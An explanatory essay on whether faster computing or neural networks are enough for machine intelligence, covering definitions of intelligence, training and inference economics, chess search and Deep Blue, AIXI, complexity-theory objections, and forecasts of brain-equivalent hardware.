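# Whether computing speed or neural networks are enough for intelligence, and whether networks solve real problems

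## The two doubts and the terms needed to judge them

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually a machine, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined it as an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The idea goes back at least to 1965. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of it, credits the basic argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". (Good added that such a machine could design better machines still, which people now call the intelligence explosion.)

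Both definitions depend only on performance, so a machine that gets its results by brute calculation would count just as much as one built on a deep insight into thought.

The usual argument for expecting superintelligence is that computing power keeps growing, and that enough of it will produce human-level intelligence and still more will produce superintelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized a version of this argument in a 1993 essay. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used it to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. He reviewed estimates of the brain's processing power, how long computers would take to match it, and ways to create the software.

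There is little dispute about the growth itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by roughly 3,000.

Human-level hardware gives human-level AI only if the software is also human-level, an assumption that AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) states. AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasts, defines "human-level hardware" as a machine that performs as many computations per second as a human brain, at no greater cost. The group gave a 30% chance that such hardware already existed, 45% that it would arrive by 2040 and 25% that it would come later, but had little confidence in any of these numbers.

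People who doubt that speed is enough question that "if". They think fast calculation does not by itself produce intelligence. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any mathematician, but nobody considers it intelligent. These doubters can accept every forecast about chips and still deny that human-level intelligence follows, or that a human-level machine would become superintelligent just by running on more hardware.

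The common reply today is that nobody has to write the software, because developers can train neural networks, and training turns computing power into software. People who doubt networks dispute this reply. They accept that networks do very well on benchmark-style problems, which people have specified and simplified for them, but deny that networks do well on open-ended real-world problems. If they are right, the impressive test results are weak evidence that training supplies what raw speed lacks.

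A person can hold either doubt without the other. Someone might think that the right program on a fast machine would be intelligent, but that neural networks are not that program. Someone else might think that networks handle real problems well, but credit good data and algorithms more than speed.

### Operations, networks, agents and benchmarks

An operation is one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. AI researchers usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are operations on numbers with a fractional part. Computing speed is measured in operations per second, but compute, in the sense most relevant here, is the total number of operations used to train a model or answer a question. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, based on figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A person doing one multiplication a second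 would need about three billion billion years to do that many. Developers do it in weeks or months by running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in parallel.

The chips run a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of numerical weights. It consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. In a network that recognises images, units in the early layers might come to respond to edges, and units in deeper layers to combinations of edges that make up a face. These responses develop as training changes the weights, without a programmer specifying the edges or faces.

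A network with a single weight can show how training works. Suppose it estimates the price of a flat by multiplying the flat's size by the weight. If the weight starts at 2 and the size is 3, the estimate is 6. The true price is 9. Training measures the error (for example, the square of the difference, which is 9) and calculates how the error would change if the weight changed a little. The slope here is 2 × 3 × (6 − 9) = −18, so increasing the weight slightly reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, the weight moves from 2 to 2.18 and the estimate from 6 to 6.54, which is closer to the true price. Real training adjusts billions of weights at once in this way, repeatedly, on an enormous number of examples.

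A language model is a neural network that has gone through this process with text. In the first and most expensive stage, it is trained to predict the next piece of a passage, using a large part of what people have put online. Later stages refine the model. One method, reinforcement learning, rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and it works most directly where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more compute per question and often gives better answers.

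An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. A plain language model can explain how to fix a bug in a program, while an agent can open the files, change the code, run it, read the error message and try again, with little or no human oversight.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. GPQA, for example, is a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress, because they are cheap to run, the same for everyone, and easy for others to repeat. But he also notes that the winning models on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, are often too specialised to the contest to be used on the real problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap"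 for the general problem that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

This reflects a difference between specified and open-ended tasks. In a specified task, such as "Change this function so that these twelve tests pass," someone has fixed the problem statement, the environment and the test of success before the system starts. In an open-ended task, such as "Customers keep leaving, do something about it," the solver must also work out what is wanted, what matters and when the job is done.

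### Enough in principle and enough in practice

Whether speed or networks are "enough" is a question about sufficiency, but people use "enough" for several different claims without distinguishing them. A thief who wants to open the combination lock on a shed must first get to the shed, so getting there is necessary but not sufficient. Trying every combination is sufficient, but it isn't necessary, since the owner opens the lock with the code.

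Now suppose the lock has three dials with ten digits each. That makes 1,000 combinations, and at two seconds per try the thief can open it within about half an hour. With ten dials there are ten billion combinations, and trying them all takes more than 600 years. The method is still sufficient in principle, because it would eventually open the lock, but it takes too long to be sufficient in practice.

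A device that tried a million combinations a second would open the ten-dial lock in under three hours. So speed can make a method that is sufficient only in principle sufficient in practice. But the device also needed a method that would eventually find the right combination, and a lock that some combination opens.

The doubt about speed therefore has a stronger and a weaker form. The stronger is that no amount of calculation would ever be enough for intelligence. The weaker is that some amount would be enough, but it is far more than anyone will ever have. Facts about chips and budgets can settle only the weaker form. The doubt about networks divides in much the same way. Somebody may believe that no setting of the weights would solve a certain kind of problem, or that a good setting exists but training with the data people actually have will not find it.

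### What would count as intelligence

None of this helps much until "intelligence" is defined in a way that evidence can test. These arguments mostly rely on three definitions, and what counts as evidence differs among them.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through definitions from psychologists and other experts and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". ("Agent" here is wider than the software sense above. It covers anything that acts and perceives, a dog included.) They then made the definition mathematical. An environment sends the agent observations and rewards, where a reward is a number for how well things are going, and the agent responds with actions. Write V(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale that stops at 1. The agent's intelligence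 is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ whose total reward stays within that limit.

K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Simple environments dominate the sum, but an agent still has to do well in many environments to score highly.

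Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has very little intelligence by this measure. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records how well each action has worked after each observation and repeats the best one nine times out of ten. The crude program ranks higher because it can learn simple patterns almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess. Modest success at a hundred unrelated tasks is therefore far stronger evidence of intelligence than another chess victory, which adds almost nothing.

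The measure is hard to use. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the greatest expected reward, gets the highest possible score. But AIXI is not computable either, and Legg and Hutter add that even if K were computable, the remaining calculation would be infeasible.

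Chollet has a different complaint, which is that skill depends heavily on what a system knew at the outset and how much it practiced. Developers with unlimited data can therefore give a system as much skill as they like at a given task. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the more intelligent one will end up more skilled. A person who plays chess well must be intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player had to learn it with a general ability to learn. A machine that reached the same level some other way need not be intelligent.

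Chollet judges intelligence by performance on unfamiliar tasks after little practice, which he designed his ARC puzzles to measure. He considers a high score weak evidence if the system has practised on millions of similar problems. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's wish for one absolute scale for all possible minds, and thinks a measure has to specify its range of tasks, in practice the tasks that matter to humans. I think the two formulas also imply a deeper difference, because Legg and Hutter's makes no deduction for built-in knowledge. A machine built with good strategies for a vast range of environments could do very well on their measure and poorly on Chollet's.

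The remaining definition is based on whether a machine can do the work people do, rather than on theory. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) collects several versions, most of them definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for AI at roughly human level in all areas. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in 2018 of systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, prefers an "Economic Turing Test", which an AI passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing that it is an AI. Mann's threshold for "transformative AI" is passing this test for half of all jobs, weighted by the money they involve.

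The evidence here is finished work that is good enough for people to pay for. How the machine learned to do it is irrelevant, and an exam result is at best weak evidence. The required level of performance still varies a good deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes one definition that requires doing most professions at the level of a typical human, and another that requires doing virtually all cognitive tasks at the level of the best professionals. Only the second comes near Bostrom's superintelligence.

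*A Definition of AGI* (2025) aims to measure the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person. It calls AI with these abilities "human-level AI", as opposed to "economy-level AI", and says it does not directly predict automation. A system could pass every test of that kind and still be a poor employee, which is roughly what people who doubt networks would expect.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used sources from 2024 and 2025 to test, under different definitions of AGI, the claim that current systems already qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance could certify the claim, but those based on skill acquisition or on a full profile of human mental abilities did not. Definitions based on economic work gave no verdict, for lack of evidence that the systems were replacing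 labour. The exact verdicts should be treated with some caution because one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring. Still, two people can agree on everything a network has done and disagree about whether it is intelligent, and more test results of the same kind will not settle their disagreement.

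## What computing speed is and what more of it can do

When people say that computers are getting faster, they may mean that one answer arrives sooner or that a data centre produces more answers in a day. The two can differ by a factor of hundreds, so it matters which one a forecast relies on.

### Serial speed, throughput and compute

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It cannot start on a token until it has finished the one before, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. Serial speed is how quickly a machine gets through steps that have to happen in sequence. Throughput is how many operations the machine performs per second, including those it does at the same time for different users. Compute is the total number of operations a job takes. Writing a thousand tokens for one person takes about as much compute as writing one token each for a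 thousand people. But the one person has to wait for a thousand steps, because the machine can only write tokens at the same time if they are for different people.

A chip's clock speed is a poor measure of how fast an AI thinks, because a clock tick is far too short for any useful piece of work. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post, makes this point against a popular argument that machines should think millions of times faster than people. The argument compares the connections between brain cells, which fire at most about 100 times a second, with a modern chip's clock, which ticks about a billion times a second. On the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, even the smallest matrix multiplication (the step in which a layer of a network applies its weights) takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one that makes good use of the chip takes about 100. A large language model might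 have 100 layers with two such multiplications in each, and every layer has to wait for the one before. At 100 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per token, so the model produces 50 tokens a second. A person typing quickly manages perhaps one word a second, so the model on that chip is tens of times faster, rather than millions. Newer chips are faster, but they still have to go through the layers in order.

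The same chip can serve many people at once with hardly any delay to each. Erdil (2025) explains why in *Inference economics of language models*. To write a token, the chip has to read all of the model's weights from memory. Once it has read a weight, it can apply it for every user, so extra users add almost no time until the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. For example, an H100, a later Nvidia chip, reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. It can read a model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each in just under 5 milliseconds, so a single user gets about 200 tokens a second. In those 5 milliseconds the chip can also do the arithmetic for nearly 300 users, which raises its total output to about 60,000 tokens a second without speeding up any one user's answer.

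Adding chips does help a single user, up to a point. With N chips, each has to read only 1/N of the weights, but the chips also have to exchange results several times per layer, and that takes longer the more of them there are. In a simple version of Erdil's model, the time per token is

L × m × t × 2(√N − 1) + W / (N × B)

where L is the number of layers, m the number of exchanges per layer, t the delay between neighbouring chips, W the size of the weights in bytes and B the speed of each chip's memory. For a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, with four exchanges per layer and a delay of one microsecond, eight H100s give about 155 tokens a second. Twenty-six give about 235. A hundred give only about 160, because by then the chips spend most of their time waiting for one another. Past the best number, extra chips make each answer slower, whatever the budget.

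In measurements on real systems, Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *SnowballCost* that extra chips speed up a single request less than proportionally, and that generation slows as an answer gets longer. It slows because the machine has to reread a stored record of all the previous tokens for each new one, and users cannot share that record the way they share the model's weights. On one common serving program, a million-token answer took 1.8 times as long as a straight-line projection from 131,000 tokens.

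Some work cannot be split among processors. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many of the blanks can be filled in independently, so helpers speed things up. In a hard one, each blank depends on the others, so they have to be worked out in sequence and helpers make little difference. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but more processors speed up only the easy ones. The paper suggests that mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and planning are, in general, like the hard puzzle.

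They rely on a conjecture that complexity theorists widely believe but nobody has proved, and they concede that it concerns the worst cases. A parallel method may handle most instances that come up in practice, or get close enough to the right answer. Even so, the fivefold yearly growth in training compute comes largely from running more chips for longer, and it does not make a single chain of reasoning five times faster.

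Another way to raise serial speed is to build the weights of one particular model into a chip's circuits, as the start-up Taalas does. It reports more than 17,000 tokens a second per user for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. That is around 80 times the rate in the H100 example, though heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, also relying on the company's word, puts the gain over earlier products at almost tenfold. The chip still runs Llama 3.1 8B, so it will usually fail on the same questions as an ordinary chip running that model. The extra speed allows time for more attempts or a much longer chain of reasoning, and how far that helps depends on the problem.

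### What a thousandfold speed-up buys in chess

Extra speed helps little with some problems, such as playing perfect chess by exhaustive search. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that a machine could in principle play perfectly by working through every possible continuation to the end of the game. He counted about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives 1,000^40, or 10^120. At one continuation per microsecond, that takes more than 10^106 years. Shannon wrote "over 10^90", which is correct but far lower than the actual figure. A machine a thousand times faster would still need more than 10^103 years.

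Real programs look ahead a limited distance instead. They try each of their own moves, then each reply, then each answer to the reply, and score the positions where they stop. Then they work backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. With about 35 moves per position, looking n half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) means examining about 35^n positions. Each further half-move multiplies the work by 35, so a thousandfold speed-up adds log 1,000 / log 35 ≈ 1.94 half-moves, or about one more move by each player.

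Pruning improves on this. If a move lets the opponent take the queen for nothing, the program can reject it without looking at the opponent's other replies. If the program always looked at the best moves first, it would have to examine only about the square root of the full number of positions. Each half-move would then multiply the work by √35, or about 6, and a thousandfold speed-up would add 3.9 half-moves. No program orders its moves perfectly, so the true gain is between two and four half-moves.

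Even a few half-moves can decide many games. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times the computing power went with 242 more points on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rate players. A player with a 242-point advantage can expect to score about 80%, counting a draw as half a win. At that rate, a thousandfold speed-up would add 726 points, and the faster machine would score more than 98% against the slower one.

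Software improved over the same years, so better programs probably account for some of the apparent effect of hardware. But the Deep Blue team had planned on a similar figure, 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

The work of searching a game grows exponentially with depth, so more speed adds very little depth, but it gives a large advantage over a slower opponent. A thousandfold speed-up is negligible if the aim is perfect play, though it may be decisive if the aim is to beat somebody. The exponential growth therefore doesn't show that more speed is useless, although people often conclude that it does.

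### How Deep Blue won

Deep Blue lost its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. Hsu (1999), who designed the machine's chips, recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that the match was tied after four games, and that Kasparov then pinpointed the machine's weaknesses and won the last two games easily. Hsu wrote that "computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice."

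The weaknesses arose mostly because the machine could not recognise some features of a position. Even with 480 chips and close to 40 billion positions per move, the 1997 machine's basic search went only about 12 half-moves deep, so it had to judge positions in which nobody had won yet. It did this with an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. A simple example that Shannon gave half a century earlier counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and compares the two sides. Every term comes from what human players have learned about winning. People also wrote Deep Blue's formula, and they put far more of that knowledge into it.

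For the 1997 rematch, Hsu's team prioritised chess knowledge over speed. They put as much knowledge on the chip as they could and made the importance of each feature adjustable, which let them correct a weakness between games. More work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, but they focused on chess knowledge instead. The machine still examined about 200 million positions a second. The win came from both fast search and human judgement, and it is hard to say how much each contributed because the team had also revised the chips.

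Other evidence better shows how much speed knowledge can replace. A search that stops halfway through an exchange of queens will score one side as a queen ahead, although the other side is about to recapture. Programs therefore follow captures beyond the normal limit until the position is quiet. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with this feature played as well as one without it that searched four half-moves deeper. Following the captures makes the search two to four times larger, while searching four half-moves deeper can make it a thousand times larger.

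Thompson and colleagues cite an even starker comparison, a study which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single PC from 1994. That PC had a 100-megahertz processor, which gets through perhaps 100 million instructions a second. By Hsu's estimate Deep Blue did the equivalent of 8 trillion. If both figures are about right, better software made up for a factor of around 80,000. (People don't have to supply the knowledge by hand, since later programs learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves.)

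### A dog's mind run very fast

The general argument that speed is not enough for intelligence has two premises. The first is that running a program faster only gives the same results sooner. The second is that some programs would never produce anything intelligent, however long they ran. It follows that no amount of speed would make those programs produce anything intelligent.

A toy example in Mind Matters' *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* makes the second premise hard to deny. A supercomputer and a pocket calculator try to solve x + 2 = 5 by trial and error. The supercomputer never finds the answer because it tries only negative numbers, while the calculator counts up from zero and finds it on the fourth try.

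The article then makes the much stronger claim that faster computers bring us no closer at all to human-like intelligence, because tasks such as driving and recognising images run into the halting problem. This is the proven result that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. The claim doesn't follow, because people drive without being able to determine this for every program, and a machine doesn't need to either.

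Vinge (1993) gives a better-known illustration in *Technological Singularity*. He imagines a dog's mind sped up enormously and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not, because the dog would only have its usual thoughts sooner. The essay also popularized the argument from growing hardware, but Vinge never thought that hardware was enough. He predicts that the software will take "lots of false starts and experimentation", so thinking machines will arrive only after hardware has substantially overtaken the brain.

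The first premise needs a qualification, because faster hardware changes the results of a program that works until time runs out. A chess program with three minutes per move searches deeper on a faster machine and may choose a different move. Relative speed can also change who wins. Hsu mentions that Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost to a PC program by 4.5 to 1.5 in games with little thinking time, and beat the same program by 1.5 to 0.5 under normal tournament rules. Neither player's ability had changed, but Anand used the extra thinking time better than the program did.

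Speed matters when there is a deadline, as there often is, but only for a mind or program that can do something useful with the extra steps. The dog presumably can't use them to reach human insight.

This is where defenders of the speed argument have their best reply, since nobody proposes to speed up a dog. They have in mind a machine that can already reason about anything a person can. Human thought builds on itself in a way that a dog's doesn't. A person can invent a notation, write down a proof, and use the result years later as one step in another proof. At a million times human speed, a thousand years of thinking would fit into about nine hours. People took less than 300 years to get from Newton's laws to the moon landing, and they did it without any improvement in the brain. (They also did it in large numbers and with experiments to correct them, and experiments would hold up a fast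 mind too.)

Vinge accepted that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards would surely find a way out over what feels to the prisoner like years. He called this kind of mind "weakly superhuman" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than a human-level mind running faster.

Bostrom later made much the same distinction in *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A person's advantage over a dog is one of quality, and the thought experiment is a good reason to think that speed alone does not produce quality.

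The argument against speed leaves open an indirect route. A fast human-level mind could research how to build a better mind, and Bostrom thought that in time a superintelligence of either sort could create the other. A doubter would have to argue that human-level thinkers could not design a better mind even with thousands of years to work on it. The dog example doesn't support that claim, because dogs don't do research. The argument is therefore strong against the claim that hardware alone will produce the first general mind, but much weaker against the claim that speeding up an existing general mind could lead to a better one.

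### What unlimited computation could do

One way to test whether speed could ever be enough for intelligence is to imagine having unlimited speed. Shannon considered having a chess machine search every continuation. He also considered giving it a "dictionary" of the correct move for every possible position, so that during the game it would only look up the position and play the listed move. But the dictionary would need about 10^43 entries.

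In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a similar machine for conversation. Its programmers would write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour, an enormous but finite number. When a person typed something, the machine would find a stored conversation that began with everything said so far and type out the next line. It would do as well as any human in an hour-long test of conversation. Block thought the machine obviously had no more intelligence than a toaster, and concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not only on the behaviour itself.

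Someone who defines intelligence by performance can dispute that verdict, but the machine would score zero on Chollet's definition because it never learns anything. No one could build it, because even if a speaker has only ten sensible choices for each next word, there are 10^100 conversations of a hundred words, which is far more than the about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

More computation alone also wouldn't be enough to fill in the table. A fast enough machine could generate every possible string of words, but something would still have to pick out the sensible ones. Block assigned that task to human programmers. Chess is different because its rules determine who has won, so calculation alone could fill in Shannon's dictionary.

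AIXI, the theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, doesn't need a table. It starts with every program that could be generating what it observes. At each step it discards the programs that conflict with its observations and gives each of the rest a weight of 2^(−length), as in Legg and Hutter's measure. For each possible course of action, it uses these weights to average the total reward that the remaining programs predict. It then takes the first action of the course with the highest average.

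AIXI needs no built-in knowledge of patterns, physics or chess. Suppose it has received 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. A short program that alternates forever fits these digits, and so does a longer one that prints them and then only ones. The shorter program gets much more weight, so AIXI acts mostly on the prediction that the pattern will continue.

AIXI isn't computable, so no finite speed is enough to run it, and it doesn't prove that enough calculation is sufficient for intelligence. One reason it isn't computable is the halting problem, since there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing yet ever will. Hutter also described a computable version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. He proved that, roughly speaking, this version does at least as well as any program within those limits that can be proved not to overestimate its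 own performance.

Each action takes about t × 2^l operations. When l is 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10^301. A computer a thousand times faster could handle an l about ten bits longer in the same time, which is slightly more than one character.

These machines count against the strongest form of the doubt, that no amount of calculation could produce intelligent behaviour. If some program of limited length behaves intelligently, a blind search through programs would in principle find it. But a search of that size doesn't show what a real data centre can do. Feasible machines need a method that finds good programs without trying them all, and neither Block's table nor AIXI offers one. AIXI also takes its rewards as given, so like the chess dictionary it starts with a measure of success, which open-ended tasks lack.

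### Does complexity theory set a ceiling?

Some sceptics think mathematics has already ruled out superintelligence. They point to complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 60 million billion trips, and each further city multiplies that number by at least twenty. For this problem and thousands of related ones, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most experts believe none exists, though nobody has proved it.

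Keith Adams, an investor, makes the sceptical case in a recent Pebblebed essay, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. Results about hard problems apply to any solver, however clever, so Adams expects that such problems would limit an artificial superintelligence just as they limit people. Adams also suggests using hard problems to build barriers around AI, much as cryptographers use them to protect messages. Pebblebed is a venture capital firm and the essay is partly a polemic against restrictions on AI, so Adams has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument still deserves an answer.

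Its weakest part is the claim that mathematics has no concept of intelligence that would support theorems. Legg and Hutter's measure is such a concept, even if it is hopeless as a practical test. The comparison with cryptography is also shaky, because codes depend on particular problems that nobody has proved to be hard, and a clever enough attacker, human or machine, might find a faster way to solve them.

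The main argument needs several more steps before it reaches a conclusion about superintelligence. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, sets them out roughly as follows:

1. Most of the tasks that an intelligent agent faces are hard in this technical sense.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
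4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five hold, even a very intelligent machine would change little. Gwern thinks that every one of them is questionable or false.

The reply to the first objection is that an agent seldom needs an exact answer in the worst case. Delivery companies plan routes every day. People have found the provably shortest tour for as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. People can often change the problem, too. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can manage if somebody puts barcodes on the floor.

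Gwern answers the third by pointing out that complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors. Two agents facing the same exponential problem can still differ a thousandfold in speed because one has better hardware or more careful code, and either can add more machines. How much a thousandfold speedup helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work doubles with each added item, the faster agent can handle ten more items in the same time, which is a lot if its rival can handle 20 and very little if its rival can handle 10,000.

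The writer Ramez Naam uses similar reasoning to argue against runaway self-improvement, saying that designing a mind probably gets harder faster than minds get better. Suppose that a team of intelligence 1 can build a machine of intelligence 2, that the difficulty rises with the square of the level, and that each machine has the same amount of time and works at a rate proportional to its intelligence. The machines then have intelligence 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching but never reaching 4, so there is no explosion under these assumptions. Four times the ability of a whole research team would still be a large gain, and the ceiling rises if the machines get more time or hardware. Gwern objects in particular that Naam holds resources fixed, when a capable agent would acquire more.

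The most basic problem is that superintelligence is defined by comparison with people. Hard problems limit everyone, and complexity theory gives no reason to think the human brain is near the limit. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that robots would not need fast solutions to every hard problem to defeat humanity. They would only need to be smarter than people, with better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones people got from evolution.

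Whether the premise about rewards holds depends on the activity. It fails badly for chess, where looking two to four half-moves further ahead turns an even match into a rout. It holds up better in weather forecasting, where Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power improved three-day temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would improve them by about one degree.

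## Whether enough computing power brings intelligence

The human brain shows that a kilogram and a half of tissue can be intelligent. If the brain works by processing information, some finite number of operations per second is enough for human-level intelligence, given the right program. Several forecasters tried to estimate that number and predict when a computer would reach it.

### Forecasts from the brain's speed

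In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second to match the retina. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second by this estimate.

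The last step is the weakest, because nobody knows whether a given volume of brain computes as much as the same volume of retina. Moravec also counted 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neuron count would have given 10^12, a hundredth of his volume-based figure. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he reached the same lower number in the 1970s by counting the brain's switching operations. He checked the volume-based figure against Deep Blue, which played about as well as Kasparov with what he rated as a thirtieth of that computing power. The figure is consistent with that result if Kasparov's brain is only a thirtieth as efficient at chess as a chess machine, which Moravec found plausible but had no way to measure.

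He then projected how much computing power $1,000 would buy. By the 1990s that amount was growing about a thousandfold every ten years, and at that rate it would equal the brain's computing power in the 2020s. He chose $1,000 because a machine that does what a person can do makes economic sense only if it costs less than the person.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method with higher numbers. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that matching the brain would take 10^16 calculations a second, assuming a computer only has to reproduce what each region does. Simulating every connection in detail would take 10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections each × 10^2 signals a second × 10^3 calculations per signal, or 10^19 calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations a second around 2023.

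Kurzweil supported these dates with a simple model of growth. He assumed that computing power is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Both then grow exponentially, and faster still if spending on computers also grows exponentially. The mathematics is fine, but the equations describe only hardware, so he needed a separate argument about software.

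Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, conversing so well that judges take it for a human, and that a "singularity", a rupture in human history, would come in 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he chose 2045 because he expected the computers built that year to have a billion times the power of all human brains together. AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why the threshold should be a billion.

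Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made a more careful estimate after consulting more than 30 experts. He compared four methods:

- estimating what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance
- scaling up from a part whose job machines can already do, as Moravec did
- setting an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the physics of computation
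- working from how much information the brain's parts exchange

He gave most weight to the first, which suggests that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second is enough. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create", and less than 10% likely that the task requires more than 10^21.

A single Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip from the end of 2024, now does that much, performing about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. But the comparison covers only arithmetic, and Carlsmith warns that a computer would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it. Moravec guessed that the brain stores about one byte in each of its 100 trillion connections. The B200 has about 190 billion bytes of memory, roughly 500 times less than that estimate.

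A graphics card gives a rough check on the price forecasts. Nvidia's RTX 4090 went on sale in 2022 for $1,599 and performs about 1.6 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so $1,000 bought about 10^14 operations a second. Moravec's forecast was therefore about right, if one such operation counts as one of his instructions. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, also found that hardware prices were close to his curve. Kurzweil's figure for 2023 was about a hundred times too high.

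### The objection that hardware comes without a program

A B200 chip fresh from the factory has great computing power but is about as intelligent as a pocket calculator. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar point in 2008, when he wrote that processing power is not "pixie dust" that magically solves every problem. He later extended the argument to neural networks in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he doubted that size alone could give a network structure and knowledge.

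The forecasters agreed that hardware was not enough. In a talk from about 2001, Kurzweil said that without the software "you just have an extremely fast calculator". He expected engineers to get the software by copying the brain's methods. Brain scanners were improving exponentially, and he thought it conservative to say that within 30 years scientists would have a complete map of the brain and a mathematical model of every region.

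Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against this plan in their 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near*. Their main argument was the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", because each closer look turns up more variation to explain. They also argued that a wiring diagram of the brain wouldn't be enough. In a comparison quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they wrote that someone with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would still need to know how the parts work together to simulate its flight.

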